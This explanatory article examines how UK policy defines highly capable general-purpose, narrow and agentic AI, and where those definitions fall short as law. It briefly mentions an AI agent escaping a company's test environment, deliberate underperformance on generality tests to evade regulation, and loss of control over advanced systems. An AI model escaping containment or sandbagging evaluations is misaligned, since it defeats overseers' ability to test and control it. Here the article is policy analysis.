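# General-purpose, narrow and agentic AI as categories in UK regulation

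## How the UK regulates AI and where the three categories came from

The United Kingdom regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through laws and regulators that predate current AI products. A lender that uses AI to judge loan applications answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, a company that sells diagnostic software answers to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and both answer to the Information Commissioner's Office if they handle personal data. Parliament had passed no general AI statute by October 2026. In February 2024, however, the government wrote that the most powerful AI might need its own rules, and in preparing for that possibility it distinguished three kinds: highly capable general-purpose AI, highly capable narrow AI, and agentic AI.

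### Rules for uses, applied by existing regulators

Rishi Sunak's government set out the UK's overall approach in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper published on 29 March 2023. A white paper is a policy statement that may or may not lead to legislation. The government chose five principles for every sector: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The last means that people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them, although the government said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at that stage.

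Existing regulators would apply the principles within their own remits. The government chose not to write the principles into law because it thought rigid new duties could hold back innovation and slow its response to later advances. It expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but it might drop the plan if regulators applied them well enough without one. It also rejected a single AI regulator, which it thought would cause confusion and interfere with regulators that already knew their sectors. Instead, a set of functions inside government would track risks across the economy and help regulators coordinate.

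In February 2024, after a 12-week consultation, the UK government published its response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) ("the 2024 response"). The government left the principles without statutory force and promised to keep that under review. It also asked 13 regulators, including Ofcom and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, to publish their approach to AI by 30 April 2024, and announced £10 million for regulators' skills and tools.

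This approach is usually called context-based regulation because it depends on how an AI system is used, not on the technology inside it. An AI tool that looks for superficial scratches on machinery can be low-risk even where the machinery is part of critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same treatment as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. The approach is harder on firms whose product falls within several regulators' remits. In the white paper, the UK government described a hypothetical insurer that sets premiums by algorithm and has to work out how data protection law, equality law, consumer law and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 apply. The government proposed that the regulators concerned issue joint guidance.

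Ministers applied the same thinking when they described AI by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of listing technologies. Adaptive systems learn patterns from data, often ones that people cannot easily discern, and may come to do things their programmers never envisaged, so it can be hard to explain the logic behind a result. Autonomy means that some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control, so it can be hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Customer service chatbots and programs that turn text into images have both traits.

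The description is deliberately broad. The UK government reasoned that it did not need rigid legal definitions, which quickly become outdated, because it was not creating blanket rules for particular technologies such as facial recognition. By the same reasoning, a government that does want rules for a particular class of technology has to define that class, and the three categories of 2024 are a first attempt to do so.

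### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Foundation models strained the 2023 approach more than any other technology. These are machine-learning models that learn from very large amounts of data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which process and generate text. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper of October 2023, describes how companies make them. In pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents, predicting each next word. Its guesses start out random and improve as it learns from its mistakes. In fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on carefully chosen data to give it a specialism or steer its behaviour.

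On its own, an LLM responds to text with more text. To turn a model into a product, a company builds a system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on LLMs. Engineers can also wrap a model in a "scaffold", a program that prompts the model to draw up a plan, has it carry out the plan step by step, and gives it tools such as a web browser. The model and scaffold together make an AI agent. AutoGPT, which the UK government described as the most publicised agent of late 2023, used GPT-4 in this way without changing the model itself.

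The distinction between models and systems matters for law because a few well-funded organisations develop the leading models, while a larger number of smaller businesses build products on them. A rule about models would therefore apply to a different group from a rule about systems.

The glossary in the UK government's 2024 response defines developers as the people and organisations that design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications. Deployers are those that supply or use an AI application to provide a product or service to an end user. A software firm that adapts another company's model and offers the result to patients is both a developer and a deployer. The glossary has a separate entry for organisations that invest heavily in designing, building and pre-training the most capable foundation models.

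By March 2023, ministers had recognised that foundation models fitted badly into a system that divides AI regulation among several regulators. The same LLM can be used in search engines, medical devices and legal services, so it is unlikely to fall squarely within any one regulator's remit. A defect in the model can also quickly spread to every product that developers have adapted from it. The UK government nevertheless judged that action aimed at foundation models would be premature, and worried that putting too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation.

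It did suggest one measure, monitoring training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures a computer's speed.) Ministers thought compute was much easier to assess than data or talent, and said monitoring could involve statutory reporting for models over a certain size. In the discussion paper, the UK government estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade, mostly because developers were spending more money on it.

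### From "frontier AI" to three categories

The UK government produced its first working definition of the most advanced AI while preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a discussion paper published on 25 October 2023, a week before the Summit, it warned that AI is hard to define because the technology is still evolving quickly. The organisers needed a term to set the Summit's agenda, rather than to assign legal duties, and chose "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In practice this meant mainly LLMs such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, though the government allowed that another technology might underpin frontier systems in future. The paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent a policy position of the government.

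The Summit covered frontier AI and, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, a short official introduction to the event, specific narrow AI with potentially dangerous capabilities. Narrow AI performs a single task or a small set of tasks, and the example in the discussion paper is a model for bioengineering. The scope excluded low-risk narrow systems and foundation models below the frontier.

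The organisers gave two reasons for including some narrow AI. They could not know how general or narrow the riskiest future systems would be, and they could not tell how far risks might arise from general systems using narrow ones as tools. They were concerned about misuse, for example in biological or cyber-attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international processes and to domestic work such as the white paper.

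Agents were not a separate category in that scope. The discussion paper does cover them in several paragraphs, which describe the agents of 2023 as often getting stuck in loops, being unable to correct themselves, or failing at crucial steps. But the UK government also noted that many leading researchers and companies were explicitly trying to build agents with general capabilities exceeding those of humans.

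In February 2024, the UK government wrote that it "currently" distinguished three types of AI in order to take a proportionate approach to the most powerful systems. The three types are set out in Box 1 of the 2024 response, at the end of the glossary. Highly capable general-purpose AI consists of foundation models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" at or above the level of the most advanced models. Highly capable narrow AI consists of foundation models that perform "a narrow set of tasks", normally within one field such as biology, at a similarly high level. Agentic AI completes tasks "over long timeframes and with multiple steps".

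The first category is close to what the Summit called frontier AI, and the glossary entry for AI agents repeats the one in the discussion paper word for word. The narrow category changed more. The Summit's organisers chose narrow systems for the danger they posed, whereas Box 1 defines the category by how well the systems perform. A highly capable narrow model that could not harm anyone would have been outside the Summit's scope, but it falls inside the 2024 category.

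### Legal force, and who is responsible now

None of the three categories has legal force by itself. The 2024 response is a command paper, which is a document that ministers present to Parliament, and a bill is a proposal for a law. Duties that the courts can enforce come from an Act, which is a bill that Parliament has passed and that has received royal assent, or from regulations that ministers make under an Act. A company whose model fits the first category in Box 1 therefore has the same duties under data protection, equality or consumer law as it would without Box 1.

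The UK government said that it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", and it made a case for binding requirements on developers of general-purpose systems, which could later extend to narrow systems. But a policy paper does not bind later governments, and Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have since taken office as prime minister, in July 2024 and July 2026 respectively.

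Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI since 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, puts AI strategy, public sector adoption of AI and the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce to drive overall strategy from the centre of government. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, attends Cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

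Narayan's statements so far have not changed the law. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of a House of Commons committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech on 12 October he went a little further and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, criticised the announcement accompanying the speech for bringing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

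The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and examines their safeguards, but it is not a regulator and has no power to demand a model or block a release. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the AI Taskforce on security, under an appointment announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

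AISI gets access to models through arrangements with their developers, and in September 2026 that access came into doubt. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI confirmed in a letter that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. By 12 October, after talks with the US government and the companies, Narayan had announced that AISI had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models and was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

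## The three definitions and what each requires

The definitions in Box 1 use three separate properties: the range of tasks an AI can do, how well it does them, and whether it can keep working through many steps. Highly capable general-purpose AI and highly capable narrow AI both do their tasks well but differ in range. The definition of agentic AI depends mostly on the third property.

### The conditions, one by one

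To count as highly capable general-purpose AI, a model must be a foundation model, be able to perform a wide variety of tasks, and match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". The UK government added that such models will generally range from novice to expert level, and that some will show superhuman performance across a range of tasks. The word "generally" makes this an expectation rather than a requirement, so a model that writes expert code but plays poor chess still qualifies.

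The definition of highly capable narrow AI keeps the foundation-model and performance conditions but replaces the wide variety of tasks with a narrow set, "normally within a specific field such as biology". Officials expected these models to be superhuman at their tasks, which the glossary defines as better than a human benchmark.

The performance condition is harder to apply to narrow models. In the glossary, "capabilities" covers both the range of tasks a system can perform and its proficiency at them. No narrow model can match the range of a leading general-purpose model, so here the word has to mean proficiency alone. It is also unclear which models the narrow one has to match. If they are the leading general-purpose models, a fairly ordinary specialist tool could qualify, because a program built to predict protein shapes may well be better at that task than a chatbot. If they are the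 best specialist models in the same field, only the leaders in that field qualify. The second reading fits the words "highly capable" better, but both are consistent with the text.

Unlike the other two definitions, the agentic definition does not require a foundation model or a comparison with the most advanced models. An agent must "competently complete tasks over long timeframes and with multiple steps", and it can use tools such as coding environments, the internet and narrow AI models. The government did not specify how long a timeframe must be to count as long, or whether to measure the system's running time or the time a person would need for the same job. These can differ greatly for a program that writes code in minutes.

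The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), summarising the response for clients, described agentic AI as completing tasks over long timeframes "or" tasks involving multiple steps. The "or" makes the firm's definition broader than the government's. For example, an assistant that books a restaurant table in six clicks and twenty seconds would meet the firm's definition but not the government's.

### How the categories overlap

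A narrow model can outperform every general-purpose model at its own task, and an agent can run on a mediocre model, so the three categories do not form a ranking of capability from narrow AI up through general-purpose AI to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly notes that, under European law, a model could be at the frontier of capability and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. A model also does not have to improve to become part of an agent, as AutoGPT showed by using an unmodified GPT-4.

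General-purpose and narrow AI are mutually exclusive, since a set of tasks cannot be both wide and narrow, although the government did not define the boundary between them. Agentic AI can overlap with either, partly because it is a type of system, while the other two are types of model, even though Box 1 is titled "Different types of AI systems". An agent built on a leading LLM is therefore an agentic system that contains a general-purpose model.

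The European Commission thinks this overlap is universal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes its guidance that an AI agent "will contain at least a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model". In EU law, a general-purpose model need not be among the most capable. The UK text contains no such assumption about agents, but it lists narrow models among their tools. All three categories would apply to a drug-discovery agent that ran on a leading LLM, called a specialist model to predict protein shapes, and worked for several days.

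That would be a problem for anyone writing different rules for each category. A bill would have to state whether the duties are cumulative, and whether they fall on the company that trained the LLM, the company that trained the specialist model, or the company that assembled the agent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids the sorting by using a single heading, "frontier AI", for leading general-purpose and specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on them. But this heading gives legislators no basis for treating them differently, which was the government's reason for distinguishing the categories.

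### Must a narrow model be a foundation model?

According to the glossary, developers can adapt a foundation model "to a wide range of tasks", which is hard to reconcile with a category of foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks. The glossary's wording is fairly standard. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) uses almost the same definition and treats "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" as one entry.

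There are two ways to make sense of the UK text. One is to separate what a model does now from what developers could adapt it to do. The 2023 white paper described foundation models as a base for building more specific models, so a company might fine-tune a broad model until it is useful only for chemistry. However, it is unclear whether the specialised product is still a foundation model. The other way is to look for a wide range of tasks within a single field. A model trained on the DNA of many species might support dozens of tasks, all in genetics. This interpretation works for a genome model, but not for a program that its developers trained for one job.

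The condition may therefore exclude systems that the UK government had earlier used as examples. Its October 2023 discussion paper listed three systems as powerful narrow AI: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; and DALL·E 3, which generates images. The law firm Wiggin (2023) used chess as the example in its summary of the paper. AlphaGo easily fits the paper's account of narrow AI, but it is hard to see how a program for playing Go could be a foundation model.

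In Box 2 of the 2024 response, the UK government explained what it meant by highly capable general-purpose systems and warned that highly capable AI "could be underpinned by another technology", both today and in the future. The discussion paper had attached the same warning to LLMs. Officials kept it when they moved to the larger class of foundation models, but did not allow for it in Box 1. If a company reached the frontier by some other method, its system would be highly capable under Box 2 but fall outside the first category in Box 1.

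Deleting the word "foundation" from Box 1 would solve both problems, but it would also bring chess engines into the narrow category, and they have little need for binding requirements.

### Autonomous agents and competent agents

The response defines AI agents in two ways. The glossary defines them as autonomous systems that take a series of steps "to try and complete a high-level task or goal", for example by browsing the internet, sending emails or sending instructions to physical equipment. The definition in Box 1 requires competence over long timeframes instead of autonomy.

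The two definitions classify some systems differently. The agents of 2023, which often got stuck in loops, met the glossary definition because they tried to complete their tasks, but not the Box 1 definition, because they usually failed. A system that works on a software project for a week but asks an engineer to approve every change meets the Box 1 definition if its work is good. It meets the glossary definition only if it could have carried on without the engineer, since "autonomous" there means only that a system is capable of acting without oversight. The government evidently expected some supervision, since it wrote elsewhere in the response that future agents would raise questions about how they ask for approval and how people can interrupt them.

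The competence condition is the more worrying one for a safety law. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2023) criticised definitions of AI that require a system to achieve its goals, because they exclude an autonomous vehicle that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. A law that adopted the Box 1 wording might likewise not cover an agent that deletes a company's files halfway through a job, even though the agent is dangerous because it is incompetent.

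UK regulators have no settled alternative to the definition in Box 1. *Mind The Gap* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office acknowledges there is no formal legal definition of agentic AI. The regulator's working description is a system that "integrates large language models with other tools", which requires a technical feature that Box 1 leaves open.

### Which day is "today"?

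The phrase "today's most advanced models" can mean the most advanced models in February 2024, when the government published Box 1, or those on the day someone applies the test. The companies a law would cover depend on which reading is used.

If the baseline is fixed at February 2024, the category can only grow. Every later foundation model that reaches the same level across a wide variety of tasks belongs in it, including smaller and cheaper ones as developers find more efficient methods. A fixed baseline would give developers certainty, because they could compare a model with a known group and the answer would not change. But the UK government wanted any future regulation to target "the small number of developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems", and over time a fixed baseline would cover far more developers than that.

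A moving baseline keeps the category small but makes membership temporary. A model leaves the category when its rivals overtake it, even though its own capabilities have not changed and it may have millions of users. If duties depended on the category, they would lapse when another company released a better model. Read strictly, the test would also exclude a model slightly weaker than the best ones, because it does not "match or exceed" them, so a developer could avoid the rules by staying slightly behind. The plural "models" makes the test less strict if it refers to a group of leading models, but the government did not define the group.

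The baseline in the definition more likely moves as models advance than stays fixed. The government proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could respond quickly to advances, which would make little sense with a permanent baseline. An earlier background paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), used the same definition and listed the kinds of model it covered "as of October 2023", which suggests the list would change. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) also treats the frontier as a moving boundary. It gives the wording companies adopted at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which refers to "the most advanced models", without "today's".

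A time window would remove some of the instability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

Suppose a company releases the world's best model in January and a rival releases a better one in March. Under the Forum's rule, the January model remains a frontier model until the following March, when the rival's model has been in wide use for a year. Under the strict moving reading of Box 1, it would stop being one after two months. A one-year window also covers models that were never the best, unless they trail the best by more than a year. It does not cover an old model that remains dangerous,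 and *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that its definition leaves out systems with dangerous abilities in one area and poor scores overall.

### Six cases

The table below applies Box 1 to six cases. It assumes that the protein and genome models lead their fields, that the coding agent does its jobs well, and that newer models have overtaken the one in the last row.

| Case | Foundation model? | Breadth and level | Many steps? | Category under Box 1 |
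|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a leading model | Yes | Wide; among the best | No | General-purpose |
| The same model running coding jobs unattended | Yes | Wide; among the best | Yes | General-purpose (the model) and agentic (the system) |
| Protein-structure predictor | Doubtful | One main task; best in its field | No | Narrow if it counts as a foundation model, otherwise none |
| Genome model | Yes | Many tasks in one field; best in its field | No | Narrow |
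| Chess engine | No | One task; superhuman | Arguably, over a whole game | Neither general-purpose nor narrow, but possibly agentic |
| Leading model one year later | Yes | Wide; behind newer models | No | General-purpose with a fixed baseline, none with a moving one |

The chatbot and the coding agent share a model, so a rule about general-purpose models would treat them alike. That might be right for dangers that come from the model's knowledge. But it would not account for what is new about the coding agent, which changes files and runs programs with nobody watching.

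The genome model fits the narrow category best, because developers can adapt it widely within one field. The protein predictor may be just as impressive and useful to a biologist, but its classification is open to argument because it depends on how far developers can adapt the model. Adaptability is an odd criterion if the category is meant to manage risk.

The chess engine clearly fails the first two definitions but seems to meet the agentic one, which has no foundation-model condition. An engine playing a four-hour game competently completes a task over a fairly long time and in dozens of steps. Box 1 was surely not meant to cover this. A court would probably find a way to exclude the engine, perhaps by relying on the reference to tools, but the wording is only that agents "can" use them.

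### Would the definitions work as law?

Schuett proposed six requirements for legal definitions. A definition should include the cases that need regulation and exclude those that don't. It should also be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable with the information they typically have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. He drew these requirements from EU and US legal principles, such as proportionality and legal certainty, and from good legislative practice, and he expected them to be useful in other countries. Box 1 imposes no duties, so it does not have to meet these requirements, but a bill that copied its wording would.

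Regulation based on these definitions would cover both too much and too little. The narrow category includes models that could not harm anyone, and the agentic category may include a chess engine. The definitions also miss incompetent agents, general-purpose systems that are built on another technology and, if the baseline moves, last year's leading model.

The definitions are weakest on precision. "Wide", "narrow", "long" and "competently" are matters of degree, and the government gave no measure for any of them in Box 1. Schuett rated capability-based definitions as precise, but he had in mind capabilities a machine either has or lacks, such as being able to physically manipulate its surroundings. He doubted that anyone could define the generality of human-level AI well enough for a statute, and suggested that legislators instead name specific capabilities, such as a system's ability to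 improve itself repeatedly.

The definitions do better on understandability, since they use ordinary words, but they are less practicable. A developer would have to know how its model compares with its competitors' models, some of which may be unreleased, and the UK government has observed that developers do not always know what a model can do before they test it. The definitions are mixed on flexibility. Conditions about capability should stay relevant as the technology changes, but Schuett thought it highly uncertain whether today's technical approaches will still be in use in future, which is a reason to be wary of the foundation-model condition.

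Schuett argued that vagueness comes in degrees, and that leaving a vague definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He accepted that judges interpret vague statutes all the time, which could be said in defence of Box 1, and noted that lawyers in common law countries are more used to definitions that courts develop. His argument seems right for AI in particular, because a developer deciding whether it can release a model next month gets little help from a judgment that may arrive in three years.

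Schuett advised combining how developers made a system, what people use it for and what it can do. Box 1 combines the first and the last. Its only reference to use is a passing mention of biology, and it doesn't cover danger.

### Testing for generality

The breadth condition has had more attention than the others because the EU needed a breadth condition for its AI Act. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, assessed four ways to test whether a system is general-purpose. The draft definition then before EU legislators was so broad that it might have covered linear regression, a basic statistical method. The paper cites a survey in which 45 per cent of European start-ups thought their products were general-purpose AI and another 13 per cent were not sure.

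The simplest test is the number of tasks a system can perform. Officials would list distinct tasks and set a threshold, perhaps ten, above which a system counts as general-purpose. The result depends heavily on how finely the list divides the tasks. O*NET, a database of American occupations, lists about 19,500 tasks and, separately, about 300 broader work activities. On the longer list, recommending economic policies and advising on them are separate tasks. The same model could exceed the threshold on one list but not on the other.

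A performance test measures how well the system does the tasks. This excludes, for example, a crude autocomplete program that could in theory finish a complex report, but only badly. Someone then has to choose the benchmarks and decide what score is satisfactory.

The adaptability test measures how easily a system takes on new tasks, ideally from few or no examples. A facial recognition system fails because it only works on faces. *AI Dungeon* passes even though it was sold as an adventure game. Its makers customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other capabilities.

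Emergence, the last of the four, refers to abilities that appear as developers increase a model's size, data or computing power. It is good evidence of generality when researchers observe it, but they cannot always predict it, and its absence is only weak evidence against generality.

Uuk and colleagues proposed counting a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the tests, although they thought the tests work best together. They also warned that developers might deliberately do badly on the tests to avoid regulation.

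Box 1 combines three of these tests. The "wide variety of tasks" tests quantity, the comparison with the most advanced models tests performance, and the foundation-model condition tests adaptability. For Uuk and colleagues, adaptability helps separate general-purpose AI from narrow AI, but Box 1 requires both kinds to be adaptable. The genome model, for example, is narrow under Box 1, but it might pass Uuk and colleagues' adaptability test and count as general-purpose if predicting the effect of a mutation and designing a new gene are distinct tasks.

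A year-old model still passes all four tests, because generality does not depend on what competitors are doing. Only the comparison with "today's most advanced models" can exclude it from the category.

### How other jurisdictions define the class

Such difficulties are common, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, including the UK, Japan, Brazil and the EU. They found 101 relevant documents up to 30 July 2026. Of these, 42 defined general-purpose AI or a near equivalent, and the other 59 addressed the technology without defining it.

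The researchers checked 52 definitions against six features, such as large scale, training on vast unlabelled data, and advanced performance. Just over two thirds did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes AI general-purpose. Many instead described breadth by listing kinds of content, and 18 had none of the six features because they defined generative AI by what it produces. Confusion between models and systems was also common. Half of the definitions described a model, and eight used the word "system" while listing the properties of a model, much as the title of Box 1 does.

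The paper is a working draft, and the researchers acknowledge that they built their six features partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why only the EU covers all six. Their finding about legal force does not depend on those features. Only five of the 20 binding instruments in the sample contain a definition, compared with nearly half of the non-binding documents. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments are most precise in non-binding documents, where precision matters least.

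They also found that in 15 of the 17 jurisdictions with a definition, a developer has to work out whether its model is in scope by checking whether it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power for officials to designate a model. The UK, one of the 15, has six definitions, as many as any jurisdiction in the sample, and none is in binding law.

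## General-purpose AI: why its developers were singled out for binding rules

Section 5.2 of the 2024 response makes a case for placing legal duties on the developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. The UK government singled them out because their legal responsibilities were the least clear and existing regulation covered their systems least, even though those systems carried some of the greatest potential risks.

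The argument for binding rules starts from the premise that most of the risk from AI depends on how people use it, so regulators should govern uses. But a general-purpose model has too many uses for any one regulator to oversee, the businesses that deploy it often cannot find or fix its flaws, and competition may lead its developer to break voluntary promises. The law may therefore have to place duties on the few companies that build such models. Each step of this argument is open to challenge, and no UK government has yet acted on its conclusion.

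### From many uses to a few developers

In 2024, ministers still thought that existing regulators should govern how the large majority of AI systems are used, rather than the technology itself. General-purpose models were the exception because they are used across sectors. The UK government gave the example of a model that supports automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. If the model is biased and nobody notices, both patients and job applicants may suffer discrimination. A regulator investigating one service would have no particular reason to look at the other, since the two share only the model.

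No regulator's remit covers the whole model. The developer may sell the model directly and also supply it to firms whose products fall under several regulators, so each regulator oversees one product and none supervises the training. The government acknowledged that many regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train the most powerful systems.

Existing law usually puts responsibility on the businesses that deploy AI. But a hospital or employer that deploys a general-purpose model did not choose the training data and usually cannot retrain the model, so it may be badly placed to find a flaw, judge how serious it is, or remove it. The developer is better placed to do all three, and only a few companies develop the most capable general-purpose models.

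The government had fairly general duties in mind. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks, meet corporate governance standards, or act against misuse and unfair bias. Ministers also asked at what stage it could be necessary to pause a model's development, but did not answer the question.

Events since 2024 have added another reason to look at developers. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks are now emerging while companies are still developing their systems. An AI agent that escapes from a company's test environment has no deployer and belongs to no sector, so a regulator that oversees only uses has nothing to regulate. This is a stronger objection to a purely context-based approach than the example of the hospital and the recruiter, where a regulator could at least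 examine a use.

### A rejected job application

The UK government illustrated the gap in the law with a fictional case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool from a UK company, Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool automatically shortlists candidates from their application forms and rejects Ms Smith, who is clearly suitable for the job. She gets an unsatisfactory explanation from the recruiting manager and brings a discrimination claim. An investigation finds that the tool discriminates. Quantum Talent had built it on a powerful foundation model, which a company outside the UK had trained on biased historic employment data.

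The law commonly places liability on the last company in the chain, here the accountancy firm Count Your Pennies. Quantum Talent might also be liable if it had an "agency" relationship under equality law, if a contract made it responsible, or if it had breached a duty of care and caused foreseeable damage. The developer of the foundation model is the hardest to hold liable, partly because some UK laws apply only to companies based in the UK. Data protection law would apply, but the government's example of a company that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could pursue under it was also Count Your Pennies.

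Ms Smith may therefore win her claim against a firm that had no part in building the tool. The government worried that this would harm both safety and business, because the company best able to correct the bias has little legal incentive to do so, and other small firms may decide that AI recruitment tools are not worth the risk.

The case supports new duties on foundation model developers less firmly than it first appears. Quantum Talent could probably have found the bias itself, without knowing anything about the training data, by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in a detail such as the applicant's sex. It also knew that employers would use the tool for recruitment, which the foundation model's developer may not have known. A duty on Quantum Talent to test its product might have been enough to protect Ms Smith.

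A duty on the developer, by contrast, would help only if the UK could enforce it abroad. The government said it would continue to assess the need for extraterritorial reach. The duty would also apply only to models defined as highly capable, although an older or weaker model trained on the same data could discriminate just as badly. The developer might have helped most in this case by providing information, since Quantum Talent could have tested more carefully if it had known what the training data contained.

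### What existing regulators can already reach

The UK government qualified, in a footnote, its claim about the gap between regulators. The ICO has used data protection law against organisations whose AI systems mishandled personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that duties under competition and consumer law apply to developers as well as deployers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can require manufacturers to take unsafe medical devices off the market, and serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution.

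Each of these regulators' powers is tied to a subject. This is a difficulty for opponents of new duties, who could reasonably argue that the regulators should use the powers they have before Parliament creates more. The ICO can act only where personal data is involved, the MHRA where there is a medical device, and the CMA where there is a problem with competition or the treatment of consumers. A model that helps someone plan a cyberattack may involve none of these. The MHRA's powers also apply to the manufacturer of the device, which may only be a customer of the company that trained the model.

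Finance shows that a power over suppliers can also go unused. Since 2023, the UK's critical third parties regime has allowed the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England to investigate and take enforcement action against non-financial firms that provide critical services to the financial sector. These firms can include AI and cloud providers, but the government has to designate them first. According to CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found in January 2026 that the government had not designated any firms, even though more than 75 per cent of UK financial services firms were using AI. The committee asked ministers to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

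In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, objected that UK law still applied to AI mainly at the point of deployment and left responsibility with users rather than designers. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* adds that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

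This is close to the 2024 diagnosis, but the committee recommends legislation for the entire AI supply chain, with heavier obligations for higher-risk systems and a single AI regulator. The Conservative government had rejected a single regulator and proposed duties for only a small number of developers.

### The objection that generality makes a poor target

The UK government saw the many uses of a model as a reason to regulate its developer. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) start from similar facts but think they are a reason to regulate something else, because uses with no common purpose have no common risk for a rule to address.

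Developers train task-specific AI to predict a particular outcome. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person. They raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them all. A general-purpose model can do this work too, but it can also write children's stories, where the concern is unsuitable content, or draft legal documents, where it may invent facts or expose a client's secrets. Programmers who use it may introduce security vulnerabilities into software.

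A rule for the model itself has to leave out the details that make each of these uses risky. The uses still share technical properties such as the model's size, which are easy to measure but often a poor guide to harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules of this kind tend to be broad but shallow.

General-purpose models are also harder to test. An evaluator can check a hiring tool against known outcomes because the tool has a defined task. A general-purpose model has no defined task, and tests of its general abilities may not predict how it behaves once another company has adapted it. This supports the view that Quantum Talent was better placed than the foundation model's developer to test for discrimination.

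Legal responsibility is also hard to trace back to the developer. Courts generally hesitate to blame the maker of a general-purpose product for uses it could not foresee, and telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Tracing responsibility is harder still when another company fine-tunes the model. An investigator can remove a crashed car's brakes and examine them separately, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. A court would have to work out which company's changes caused the harm, and Wang and colleagues expect this to make cases longer and more expensive.

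Rules that target one technology can also encourage companies to switch to another. EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. These methods still produced crops with commercially desirable traits, and their risks may be comparable or even greater. Developers could similarly avoid a UK law restricted to foundation models by reaching the same capabilities through other means.

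Wang and colleagues do not want to exempt developers from responsibility, because developers control the systems they release and a small number of them supply many other businesses. Wang and colleagues also accept rules based on technical properties as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of regulating exceed the costs. The main candidates for such rules are catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over an advanced system, because a penalty after the event would come too late. Even then, regulators should look for other barriers to strengthen, such as controls on dangerous biological materials.

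This exception supports part of the UK proposal but weakens the case for the rest. Discrimination in recruitment is a serious harm, but regulators can define the task, measure the outcome and compensate the victim. Duties on developers are much easier to justify for biological weapons or loss of control, where there may be no lawful use to regulate and no chance to correct a mistake. The government made the same argument for both kinds of harm and illustrated it with discrimination in recruitment, the weaker example.

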